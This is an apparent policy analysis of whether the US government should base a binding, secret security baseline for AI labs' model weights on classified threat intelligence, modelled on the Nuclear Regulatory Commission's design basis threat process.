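# Classified Threat Intelligence as the Basis for a Government-Set Security Baseline for AI Labs

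## Threat baselines, secrecy and AI lab security today

A security baseline is the minimum protection that a government requires or asks a whole class of firms to maintain. The baseline for US nuclear power plants is unusual because each plant must be able to defeat an attacker whose detailed description draws on intelligence and is not public. In 2026 the same idea came up for AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. A thief would most want a lab's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. US officials worry most about theft by foreign intelligence services, and much of what the government knows about those services is in files that almost nobody at a lab is allowed to read.

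Opinions on what to do about this fall into roughly three groups. Some people want a binding baseline that is based on intelligence and kept secret from the public. Others want the agencies to share intelligence with labs that want it and keep the standards voluntary. A third group thinks a standard should be public, so that customers, researchers and legislators can read and challenge it.

### Why a security rule needs an attacker

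How secure something is depends on who is attacking it. A bicycle lock that stops a passer-by fails against a thief with an angle grinder. A security rule that doesn't specify the attacker can require "adequate" protection, which leaves the firm to decide what is adequate, probably based on the protection it already has. Or the rule can list controls, such as encrypting the weights, giving staff hardware login keys, and keeping access logs for a year.

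The government can publish lists of this kind, and an auditor can check a firm against one in a week without knowing anything secret. But a firm can meet every requirement and still be breached, because attackers look for weaknesses that the list's drafters didn't think of.

A design basis threat, or DBT, is the official description of the attacker that a site must be able to defeat. The term comes from engineering, where a reactor's design basis includes the earthquake or flood it must survive. A DBT sets out the adversary's characteristics, including the number of attackers, their skill, their tools and any help from an employee. The US nuclear regulator's public rule describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and to die, who may come in more than one team and who may have an insider working with them. The rule does not give the number of attackers. The regulator works out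 the missing figures from intelligence about real attackers.

A DBT for an AI lab might require it to stop fifty skilled people from copying the weights, assuming they have a year, two software flaws that nobody else knows about and one recruited engineer (the figures are invented). The lab chooses its own security measures, such as encryption or login keys, and then has to show that they would work, which in practice means having somebody play the attacker and try. This is much harder to satisfy with paperwork alone than a checklist is. The government also has more to do, because it has to know the attacker well enough to describe it and has to revise the description as the attacker improves.

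A DBT also limits what the firm must defend against. If an attacker is stronger than the one described, the state must either deal with that attacker or accept the risk. Changing any figure in the description therefore shifts costs between the firm and the public, which gives both a reason to contest the figures.

Governments have two reasons to keep the figures secret, and people often confuse them. The first is to protect the defense, because an attacker who learns that a site must stop six people will bring seven. The second is to protect the intelligence source. If the published description includes a technique that only one foreign unit uses, that unit will learn that someone has been watching it. The first reason would apply even if officials had made up the attacker, while the second applies only when the description is based on intelligence, and it requires much tighter handling.

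### Who may read a secret

The government restricts classified information to approved people because its release would harm national security. The US system has three levels, which officials assign based on the harm they would expect from a leak: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. A report that a foreign service has started approaching engineers at AI labs might be Secret. If the report included details that could help identify the agent who supplied it, it would probably be Top Secret.

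A person needs a security clearance to read either version. A clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that the person may see classified information. An individual cannot apply without a sponsor, which must be an agency or an already cleared employer. Companies need an equivalent called a facility clearance. For example, a firm that will build a naval radar must hold one before the Navy can give it classified specifications.

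To read a classified file, a person needs both a clearance and a need-to-know, meaning that their current job requires that particular information. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance for work on submarine reactors, for example, may not read files on Chinese hacking units out of curiosity. This rule limits what a lab can gain by hiring former intelligence officers. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from the intelligence agencies. These recruits bring experience and good habits, but their access to current files ended when they left, and a new employer cannot restore it.

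The law also keeps some unclassified information from the public. Transport has "sensitive security information", such as the procedures that airport screeners follow. The nuclear industry has "safeguards information", which includes the details of the attacker that power plants must plan for. People at a plant can read it without a security clearance if they pass a background check and need it for their work. A security baseline could therefore be secret without being classified. A government could use classified intelligence to write a description of the attacker, then issue it at this lower level so that a lab's security engineers could use it. It is harder to say whether the description would still be useful after officials had removed everything that might expose a source.

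### How well the labs are protected now

The usual security scale for labs comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to US national security work. In 2024 RAND defined five security levels for model weights, each by the attackers that a lab at that level could probably stop. The attackers are amateurs at level 1 and professional hackers working opportunistically at level 2. At level 3 they are criminal syndicates and malicious insiders, with about ten experienced people, several months and up to $1 million. At level 4 they are the leading state hacking organizations in their ordinary operations. At level 5 they are the most capable of those organizations pursuing a top-priority target, with perhaps a thousand people, years of work and up to $1 billion. The levels are in effect five published design basis threats, though no law requires a lab to meet any of them.

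On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the newspaper's sources for the ratings were two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the story. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", a level she considers well below what is needed to defend against China.

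Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, but the rating could be too high as well as too low, since an outsider who cannot see the defenses cannot see the holes either. The objection is also weak support for the idea that the company might be at level 4, because Anthropic had already conceded that it was not. In an August risk report, as Faisal recounts, the company described two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states using novel chains of zero-day flaws (weaknesses that the software's maker does not yet know about). It added that no frontier developer meets that bar. The case against OpenAI is weaker, consisting of the two anonymous sources, Rosen's judgment and a remark by a competitor.

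A company that writes down which attackers it plans to stop, and which are out of scope, has written its own design basis threat. In that sense, labs already set their own threat baselines. People dispute whether the government should set them instead, and whether it should use information that only its intelligence agencies have.

Non-state groups can also break into AI labs. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of a competitor's AI. Breaking into a company does not necessarily give access to its model weights, so the episode does not settle where OpenAI belongs on RAND's scale. It does suggest that descriptions of attackers based on head counts and budgets will go out of date quickly if AI lets three people do work that used to take ten.

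One reason the labs are not already at level 4 is that better security could slow model development. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that, according to Rosen, improvement would require cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly, and giving fewer employees access to sensitive material. Rosen wants the government more involved and thinks labs would benefit from classified threat assessments. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), went further and told the *Financial Times* that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Sharing intelligence with the labs and legally requiring them to improve security are separate measures, and a government could adopt either one alone.

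### What the White House ordered in June 2026

President Trump signed two relevant documents in the first week of June. The first, on 2 June, was Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a system for the most capable models. The NSA handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and CISA is the civilian cyber-defense agency.

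The system begins with a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at cyber operations. The agencies set a threshold on the benchmark, and the NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". Under a voluntary framework, developers may also ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. They may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order itself does not define "covered frontier model", and that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers stay out.

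This secret threshold measures what a model can do and does not set out how a lab must guard it. A model could pass the threshold while its weights sat on a badly protected server, and the NSA director's designation would not require the lab to move them. Section 3 mentions cybersecurity and insider risk only as conditions on the access that developers give to the government, so the wording seems to protect models in federal hands. That is a sensible worry, since the Congressional Research Service warned that a concentration of sensitive model details in federal systems could itself attract attackers. At most, a future baseline could use the benchmark to decide which models need the strongest protection, but the benchmark does not define the attackers that labs would have to defend against.

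Under its closing provision, section 3 cannot be read to authorize a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. This limit applies only to section 3, and does not restrict Congress or any powers that agencies hold under other laws. The administration used such powers within weeks, when the Commerce Department turned to export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from an organization that places technical experts in federal offices. The limit also does not mention security requirements, but section 3 grants no power to impose them. A rule that labs must protect their weights against a stated attacker is not obviously a licensing requirement, although a rule that barred training until a lab passed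 a test would come close to one.

The White House issued the second document, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June. Most of it concerns the government's own use of AI, but two passages are more relevant to lab security than anything in the executive order.

Section 4(c) directed the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days, working through the NSA's AI Security Center. The aim is to protect the country's most advanced AI, including against malicious distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint exercises in which a friendly team attacks the system, help with vetting staff, shared research, stronger protection for data centers and the kind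 of technical support defense contractors receive. This is a generous offer for a lab worried about foreign spies, but participation is voluntary, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum repeats the word "willing". A lab that accepts has no duty under the memorandum to change anything.

Section 5(e) called for a joint strategy, also within 120 days, with guidance that "establishes baseline AI security practices for the national security enterprise". The memorandum defines that enterprise as the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Labs are not included, and Horizon describes the task the same way. Agencies buy models from labs, however, and could extend the practices to them by writing them into the contracts. The memorandum does tell agencies elsewhere to use contract clauses, but to prevent vendors or adversaries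 from switching off or altering systems the military depends on.

The 120-day deadline passed on 3 October 2026. By early December, no public version of the section 5(e) strategy or list of companies in the section 4(c) partnerships had appeared. The agencies may still have met the deadline, because section 5(e) asked them only to submit the strategy to four senior officials "for review prior to publication". Little is public about the executive order's testing program either. It was under way by late August, when DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Critics have objected that the program's framework remains unpublished.

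Most of what came out in October concerned other things. On the 4th, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (his preferred name for AI is "super intelligence") to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and others. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that CISA had no visible part in it. By the 16th, the task force had started work on a 120-day clock and had told labs to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Four days later, the NSA (2026), whose AI Security Center now seems to be called the Super Intelligence Security Center, joined other agencies in publishing ten practices for handling incidents during AI testing. The practices deal with AI agents that act outside their users' intent, and they don't describe a thief for labs to plan against.

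No classified security baseline for AI labs is publicly known, though one could exist in secret. Section 3(d) of NSPM-11 provided for a classified annex by early September, and outsiders cannot tell whether it mentions the labs. But the memorandum directs agencies rather than companies, and a company's security team could not use an annex it had never seen.

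## How the US nuclear regulator turns intelligence into a requirement

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), headed by five commissioners, licenses the country's commercial nuclear power plants and sets their security rules. It has had a design basis threat since the late 1970s. By 2003 it had revised it only once, adding a vehicle bomb after the World Trade Center attack and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant, both in 1993. A second revision followed the September 11, 2001 attacks. Much more is public about that revision because a House subcommittee chairman asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine it. The public edition of GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) leaves out the numbers and the names of weapons but covers each step from the first intelligence reports to the new barriers at the plants.

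### What the analysts start with

The NRC's Intelligence Liaison and Threat Assessment Branch reads intelligence that other agencies supply; the NRC collects none itself. The NRC web page *Threat Assessment* lists routine contact with the FBI, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security.

Some information also comes from the plants. On the night of 24 March 2026, staff at the Byron plant in Illinois saw a drone cross the protected area, and less than an hour later guards and local police spotted two more. According to an NRC incident log, the plant contacted the FBI, the aviation authorities and the county sheriff, and a report went to the threat branch for review. The Information Assessment Team, an on-call group, assesses every threat that plants report and can send an advisory to selected plants. An advisory alerts a plant's security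 managers to a possible threat, but it doesn't change the attacker they have to plan for.

The attacker described in the design basis threat changes through a slower process. Once a year, the branch writes a report for the commissioners on the threat environment and whether the design basis threat is still valid. At the time of GAO's study, it did this twice a year. If something serious comes up between reports, the staff must tell the commissioners immediately. NRC's *Recently Released Commission Documents for 2026* (2026) lists this year's briefing, a closed session on 23 April.

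### How a capability gets onto the list

A weapon or tactic must pass a screening process before it enters the design basis threat. The staff began developing this process in 1999 to make their recommendations more consistent. As a hypothetical example, they would immediately drop a type of rocket launcher from consideration if the design basis threat already included it, or if a foreign military would be more likely to use it than a terrorist group.

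If the launcher passes the initial screening, the regulator's analysts look at who has used it, where they used it, and whether that group operates in the United States or only abroad. A launcher fired in a civil war counts for less than one fired in a stable country, where attackers have more trouble moving people and equipment undetected. The analysts check how often terrorists have used the launcher and whether it is for sale on the open or black market. They also consider the target, tactics and motive of past attacks. GAO gives the example of the Moscow theater that Chechen rebels seized in 2002, which had much less security than a nuclear plant. The analysts may go back to the intelligence agencies with questions before deciding whether to recommend that the commissioners require plants to defend against the launcher.

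This checklist guides judgment and has no scoring formula. The analysts also had very little direct evidence, because almost none of the intelligence concerned nuclear plants. They had to reason from attacks on other targets, mostly in other countries.

For example, the staff set the number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells worldwide. They rejected a larger number because a bigger cell would be more likely to be discovered before it could act. Several teams had struck on the same morning on September 11, but the staff concluded that several cells would not necessarily attack the same plant. Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO that they had no information contradicting this. But they also said that the size of a future attack was uncertain and that they knew little about threats to nuclear plants, so their failure to object is weak support for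 the number.

The analysts had better data on vehicle bombs. The largest in the United States, at Oklahoma City in 1995, was equivalent to 4,800 pounds of TNT, and one of the largest anywhere hit a US military residence in Saudi Arabia a year later. But NRC staff and contractors relied largely on professional experience to estimate how much weight each attacker could carry, balancing the value of extra equipment against the loss of speed.

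### The draft and the vote

In January 2003 NRC staff sent a draft to plant owners, the industry's trade group (the Nuclear Energy Institute), other federal agencies and the affected states. They asked the industry what a private guard force could reasonably defend against, what the defenses would cost and how long they would take to build. The analysts normally finish their threat assessment before anyone comments on it, but this time the NRC did both at once to save time. In GAO's view, this made it look as if industry objections had shaped the assessment.

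The commissioners received the final draft in April, along with a summary of the comments, the industry's cost estimates and an updated threat assessment. They decided by majority vote.

| Part of the threat | What the staff recommended | What the commissioners did |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | An increase, to within the range of most known terrorist cells | Accepted it |
| Vehicle bomb | A larger bomb, sized from past attacks | Accepted it, though one commissioner wanted a still larger bomb |
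| Weapons | A longer and more precise list | Accepted most of the list and removed two weapons |
| Weight carried by each attacker | A limit that reflected the need to move fast | Lowered it |
| Help from an insider | An insider who might be active or passive | Accepted it, but added that vetting staff can make an active insider less likely |

The commission removed the two weapons even though the intelligence supporting their inclusion was strong. Investigators had found one in weapons caches inside the United States. The other appeared in captured terrorist training videos and was easy to obtain. The document summarizing the commission's changes gave no reason for the removal. In written comments on the vote, one commissioner called them weapons of an enemy of the United States, a category that plants don't have to defend against. Another agreed that the threat had grown but wanted the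 staff to work out whether private guards could reasonably be expected to handle it.

GAO accepted that commissioners may consider what is reasonable to expect of private guards, but objected that they had no written criteria for deciding this. Without criteria, nobody could check whether the commissioners had weighed cost or the help that police and the military might provide. NRC officials replied that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion, which is true but is also the purpose of having criteria.

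The Department of Energy has its own design basis threat for sites where attackers could release radioactive material. It used intelligence on terrorist cells and vehicle bombs similar to the NRC's, but its design basis threat included weapons that the NRC's did not, and GAO found the NRC's version generally less rigorous. Two agencies can therefore set different requirements from similar intelligence. Intelligence narrows the range of plausible attackers, and officials then decide how much of that range the site's operator must defend against.

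The commissioners also supported clarifying that "defend" does not mean plants must literally "defeat" an attack, since requiring that could push private guards into offensive tactics that the law forbids them. A plant has to stop attackers from destroying or disabling the equipment that prevents a release of radiation, but it can meet this requirement even if all the attackers escape.

### From secret orders to a public rule

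The NRC issued the new design basis threat on 29 April 2003 as orders to the plants. Owners had a year to submit new security plans and until 29 October 2004 to put them into effect. A plan describes the site's layout and barriers, the minimum number of guards protecting vital areas, and the response to each kind of attack in the design basis threat. The NRC reviews and approves the plan, then inspects the plant against it. It also tests plants with mock attacks, in which the attackers may use only the numbers, weapons, explosives and tactics that the design basis threat allows. By November 2005 it had run these mock attacks at 20 of the 65 sites. The industry put the cost of all its security improvements since September 11 at more than $1.2 billion.

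Orders are fast, and the NRC can keep their details from the public, so outsiders had no opportunity to comment on the new attacker. Congress changed that in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which told the NRC to revise the design basis threat by rulemaking, with a public draft and a comment period. The act also listed twelve factors for the commission to consider, which the NRC sets out in a page of questions and answers. Most describe possible attacks:

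- the events of September 11;
- physical, cyber, biochemical and other terrorist threats;
- several coordinated teams with a large number of people;
- help from several employees of the plant;
- suicide attacks;
- attacks by water or air;
- large explosive devices and other modern weapons;
- attackers with a sophisticated knowledge of how the facility works;
- fires, especially long ones;
- coordinated attacks on shipments of spent fuel.

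The other two were the theft or diversion of nuclear material and the adequacy of plans to protect the public around a plant after an attack.

Congress required the commission only to consider these factors, which in practice left it a lot of discretion. The 2003 orders already covered some of them, including suicidal attackers, explosives and an assault from the water, and the commission says it incorporated others "as appropriate". For example, the list includes water and air on the same line, but the commission put boats in the design basis threat and left aircraft out. The commission considers defense against an air attack mainly the federal government's job, though plants must take readily available measures to limit the consequences.

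The final rule, which opponents later challenged in court, appeared on 19 March 2007. GAO's follow-up notes list the main additions to the public text: cyberattacks, bombs delivered by boat, and adversaries who are willing to kill or die and who know which equipment to target. The rule covers power reactors and the fuel facilities that handle the most sensitive nuclear material. Much of it was not new for existing plants, because its general requirements were similar to those in the 2003 orders.

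### What the public can read, and who reads the rest

The public part of the design basis threat is section 73.1 of the NRC's regulations. It covers two threats, radiological sabotage (damaging a plant to release radiation) and the theft of material that could go into a nuclear weapon. It describes the attackers in general terms, and the version in force when GAO wrote gave their number only as "several". It requires a plant to plan for a truck bomb but doesn't give the bomb's size. The number of attackers, the list of weapons and the sizes of the bombs are in non-public guidance, as safeguards information.

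The material comes in three layers: an intelligence assessment classified Secret, the design basis threat itself, which is held at the lower level of safeguards information, and the public rule. The first two appear on the agenda that the NRC (2026) published for a closed meeting on 4 June. Participants were to spend an hour on the intelligence assessment, then half an hour on the design basis threat and nearly an hour on discussion at the safeguards level. Industry representatives were invited along with federal and state agencies, but only people with the right clearance and a need-to-know could enter.

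A few cleared people from the industry may see some of the reasoning behind the attacker that plants must plan for. The people who write a plant's security plan work from the resulting description, which they can read without a clearance, but each may read only the parts that their job requires. An engineer placing the vehicle barriers, for example, has to know the size of the truck bomb but has no obvious need for the list of rifles. Most of the workforce has no reason to see any of the description. The public also cannot see the security plans or the results of mock attacks. Because the underlying intelligence stays classified, most of the people who have to comply cannot judge whether it justifies the requirements.

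Plants may store safeguards information only on computers with no network connection and may discuss it by phone only over NRC-approved equipment. In *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, the NRC concedes that it has treated this material more like classified information than its status warrants. The proposal would let people view it on networked computers through a protected system and discuss it over commercial products that meet a federal encryption standard. The NRC says that stand-alone computers are a particular burden for companies designing new reactors, which need the details of the attacker while they are still deciding the plant's layout.

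### One attribute from start to finish: the bomb on a boat

Nuclear plants need large amounts of cooling water, so many are on rivers, lakes or the coast. The structure that draws in the water is an obvious target for someone with a boat full of explosives.

When the staff considered this threat for the 2003 revision, they started with intelligence on the waterborne bombs that terrorists had used or built, which gave them a range of sizes. They then looked at the boats typically found near nuclear plants, most of which could carry only a limited load. Finally, they considered the target, the intake structure. A bomb of the size they recommended would damage it significantly, and a bigger one would add little.

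Only one of these three considerations came from intelligence. A marina manager could have supplied the second, and a structural engineer the third. That may explain how the analysts reached a figure with so little information about plots against nuclear plants. It also means that declassifying the intelligence would not be enough for an outsider to reconstruct the requirement.

The waterborne assault then went through the same stages as everything else: the January 2003 draft, the vote, and the April orders, with the bomb's size in the non-public part. Each plant's new security plan had to include a response to an attack from the water. The NRC did not tell plants which defense to use, because what works depends on the site. A plant on a wide river might need a floating barrier some distance from the intake, while one that draws water through a narrow canal might be able to block the canal.

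Two years later Congress put water-based threats on its list of factors, and in 2007 the NRC added the waterborne bomb to section 73.1. This made it public that plants must plan for one. The size of the bomb they must plan for remained secret, so a member of the public who thinks it is too small has no way to show it.

The same rule added cyberattacks to the public text, but their similarity to bombs is limited. A boat near a plant can carry only so much explosive, and an intake structure can only break once. Hackers face no such physical limits. Their tools can improve in months, and they can try again after failing. An annual review based on past attacks is therefore much better suited to boat bombs than to cyberattacks.

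### The enemy of the state

Section 50.13 of the NRC's regulations, which dates from 1967, exempts a plant's owner from having to protect it against an attack by an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. A utility cannot hold off an air force, and national defense is the government's job. According to NRC officials, the commission was thinking of Cuba, which might have attacked a plant in Florida.

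The wording became a problem after September 11, because "other person" could easily cover al-Qaeda. The commission did not read it that way in 2003, so plants had to prepare for terrorists. But the exclusion still affected the result. The analysts' first screen removed capabilities more typical of a foreign military, and at the vote a commissioner could object to a weapon on the grounds that only an enemy of the United States would bring it. The commission asked its lawyers for a paper on what factors make an attack the work of an enemy. The lawyers wrote an analysis, but not a document for the commissioners to approve.

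The 2007 rule narrowed the exclusion by clarifying that section 50.13 was about attacks that typically only foreign military organizations could carry out. The test became the attacker's capability more than its allegiance or hostility. GAO cited this clarification when it recorded its recommendation for explicit criteria as implemented. That seems generous, since GAO had also asked how the commissioners would decide what else was unreasonable to expect of a private guard force, which the clarification doesn't address.

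An attack with a tank or a bomber has fairly clearly passed the limit, but it is unclear whether a network intrusion has, because a state's hackers can use the same tools as a criminal gang and the victim may not learn for months who was responsible. The NRC still regards the design basis threat as focused on non-state attackers, and in June it gave this as one reason for relaxing the rules on safeguards information. Foreign states are the main concern for AI labs, so a baseline copied from the NRC's would leave out the most important attackers and might fail to protect its own secrets from them.

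### Changes in 2025 and 2026

President Trump reopened the subject on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its reactor security rules "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". Since then the agency has been changing both the attacker its rules assume and the duties that depend on that assumption, though the changes to the duties are much easier to see.

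On 3 April 2026 the commissioners approved a plan to cut back security inspections. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* says the new approach needs about half the resources and keeps the program's basic goals. By 2028 plants will run their own mock attacks while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

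The proposed rule followed in June. It would keep the design basis threat as the benchmark but remove the current minimum of ten armed responders at each plant. With the commission's approval, a plant could rely entirely on police or other armed responders from outside. The standard of protection would change from "high assurance" to "reasonable assurance", two terms the commission has regarded as equivalent since 2016. The NRC expects the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, to save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate.

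The proposal would also change the objective. Plants must currently prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. They would instead have to prevent any release of radiation above set dose limits. A plant that chose this route would analyze which combinations of equipment the design basis attacker could destroy to cause such a release. If no combination would cause one, even without guards or any action by operators, most of the physical security rule would no longer apply to the plant. The secret description of the attacker would then matter more than it does today, because adding two attackers or a heavier bomb to it could decide whether a plant needs a guard force.

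Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, has opposed cuts to plant security for many years. In UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), he objects that security forces would no longer have to prevent an attack that caused a worse release than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC answers that existing plants would meet the new objective by continuing to prevent core damage. This is only a partial answer, because existing plants could also choose the more flexible alternatives to save money.

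The proposal would also loosen some of the staff vetting that the commissioners relied on in 2003 when they decided that an active insider was less likely. That vetting included an annual review by a supervisor, which the proposal would no longer require if the supervisor sees the employee often enough to form a sound opinion.

In March, the agency's chair, Ho Nieh, defended the general direction, calling the plants "among the most hardened" industrial facilities in the country and probably not the most attractive target (Camacho, 2026, *US nuclear regulator defends end of post-9/11 security posture*). He may be right, but the plants became that hardened partly under requirements the NRC now wants to relax. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, adds that the agency has eliminated its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which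 housed the threat analysts when GAO studied them. The notice for the closed meeting on 4 June still listed that office, but the notice for the next one, NRC's *Closed Meeting with Industry to Discuss the Design Basis Threat* (2026), listed the reactor regulation office instead.

Both meetings were about revising the attacker described in the design basis threat. On 28 October 2025, the Nuclear Energy Institute sent the NRC a non-public letter recommending changes to the design basis threat. According to *Summary of February 05, 2026, Closed Meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute* (Simonian, 2026), 13 NRC staff met in February with 16 people from the institute, plant operators and other companies to ask what the letter meant. After the further meetings in June and July, the commissioners scheduled a discussion of "Proposed Changes to the Design Basis Threat" for 26 August. According to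 NRC's *Full Written Explanation* (2026), they voted 5 to 0 to close it because they expected to discuss classified information. No decision appears to be public. The wording of section 73.1 could stay the same if the commissioners changed only the number of attackers or the size of a bomb.

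## The case for a binding baseline built on classified intelligence

The NRC requires nuclear plants to defend against terrorists and leaves foreign militaries to the government. A binding baseline for AI labs would have to go further, because its supporters worry about foreign intelligence services. They argue that foreign states want frontier models enough to spend heavily on stealing them, and that only the intelligence agencies know what those states can do, so only the government can describe the attacker realistically. In their view, labs won't voluntarily pay to stop such an attacker, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. They conclude that the government has to require the protection and keep its description of the attacker secret, because a spy who read it would learn how strong an attack the labs are prepared for.

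These claims support different parts of the conclusion. If states want the models and labs underinvest in security, that is a reason for a mandate, but the mandate could be public. The agencies' special knowledge is a reason for the government to write the description. Only the claim about spies reading the description is a reason to keep it secret.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, comes closest to holding the whole position. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) called labs "more like private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs" than ordinary companies, and wrote that leaving them to face a hostile state alone is "a recipe for failure". For the riskiest models, he wants government-audited data centers, staff with federal clearances, and a new classification system that treats the models and the methods for building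 them as state secrets. He takes this position despite having written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy.

### What foreign states want

Current and former officials have publicly warned about theft and spying at AI labs. At the end of June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of frontier models to digital nuclear weapons and linked strict control of them to the risk of theft, according to the Russian-language report *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе* (Antipov, 2026). Three weeks later, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that foreign spies were targeting US labs, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

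The best-documented campaign, however, uses distillation rather than stolen weights. In September the NSA, FBI and CISA warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). The agencies said six China-based firms had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation relies on the answers a lab sells to its customers, so better security around the weights would not stop it. The warning is good evidence that Chinese companies want these models' capabilities, but weaker evidence that the Chinese state is breaking in to copy the models.

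Arnold relies on a harsher assessment from Gladstone AI, a consultancy with government ties. In April 2025, Gladstone judged that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important secrets, including model weights. If so, a baseline would come too late for the models of that time, but it could still protect later ones, which matter more because they are much more capable.

### What only the agencies can see

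An intelligence agency may know that a foreign unit has orders to obtain a particular lab's model weights, or that the unit is saving an undisclosed flaw in a common type of server to use in the attempt. The lab could not learn either fact from its own logs.

But labs have their own sources of threat intelligence. They monitor their networks, catch people misusing their models, and can buy intelligence from private firms. Constantin reported that the chief executive of one such firm, Strider, says spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. One industry expert complained to RAND researchers that the government shares too much tactical data, which firms can often get themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide what to spend. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, accordingly see the agencies'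 advantage mainly in strategic intelligence, such as which states are targeting labs and how hard. Such intelligence suits a design basis threat fairly well, since a design basis threat depends more on a realistic picture of the attacker than on a daily list of suspicious addresses.

The argument also assumes that the agencies have been looking for threats to AI labs. The former officials at the July hearing said US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. Mitch and colleagues suggested reviewing the government's list of intelligence priorities to make sure threats to labs rank high enough. Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos* proposes that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence create a dedicated capability to track foreign AI development. If the agencies still have to gather this intelligence, an official description of the attacker could rest on as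 little direct evidence as the NRC had in 2003.

### Who bears the loss

Suppose, using invented figures, that a theft would cost a lab $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and that a $500 million security program would cut the chance of a theft by ten percentage points. On average, the program would save the lab only $200 million, so the lab has no financial reason to buy it, even though the combined savings of $2.2 billion for the lab and everyone else would justify the expense. The lab's own loss is limited partly because it can go on selling its model after a thief copies the weights.

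Mitch and colleagues found that the same mismatch had justified security rules for nuclear and chemical plants. They add that labs also underinvest because a lab that slows down to improve its security may lose ground to rivals that don't.

The low security ratings that the *Financial Times* reported in December fit this account but don't prove it. According to the forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, reaching RAND's top level could take five years of research and development and a huge investment, so a lab could be willing to pay and still fall short. Labs also have strong private reasons to protect their most valuable asset, and plenty of money to do so.

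The main dispute is over the $20 billion figure in the example. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that there is little precedent for a security failure at an AI company causing serious harm to society, so the case for a mandate depends heavily on how much harm people expect a stolen model to cause.

### How a secret limit could deter an attacker

Suppose a site can defeat any attack costing up to $20 million, and an attacker values success at $100 million. If the government publishes that limit, the attacker spends slightly more than $20 million, gets in, and comes out nearly $80 million ahead.

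Now suppose the limit is secret, and the attacker thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from $10 million to $150 million. Spending less than $10 million is certain to fail. Above that, each extra $1 million raises the chance of success by 1 in 140, which is worth only about $714,000 to an attacker who values success at $100 million.

| Attacker spends | Chance of success | Average value of success | Average result |
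|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0% | $0 | Loses $10 million |
| $45 million | 25% | $25 million | Loses $20 million |
| $80 million | 50% | $50 million | Loses $30 million |
| $115 million | 75% | $75 million | Loses $40 million |
| $150 million | 100% | $100 million | Loses $50 million |

Every level of spending loses money on average, so the attacker does best by not attacking. The site's defenses are the same as before, and an attack costing $21 million would still succeed, but the attacker doesn't know that.

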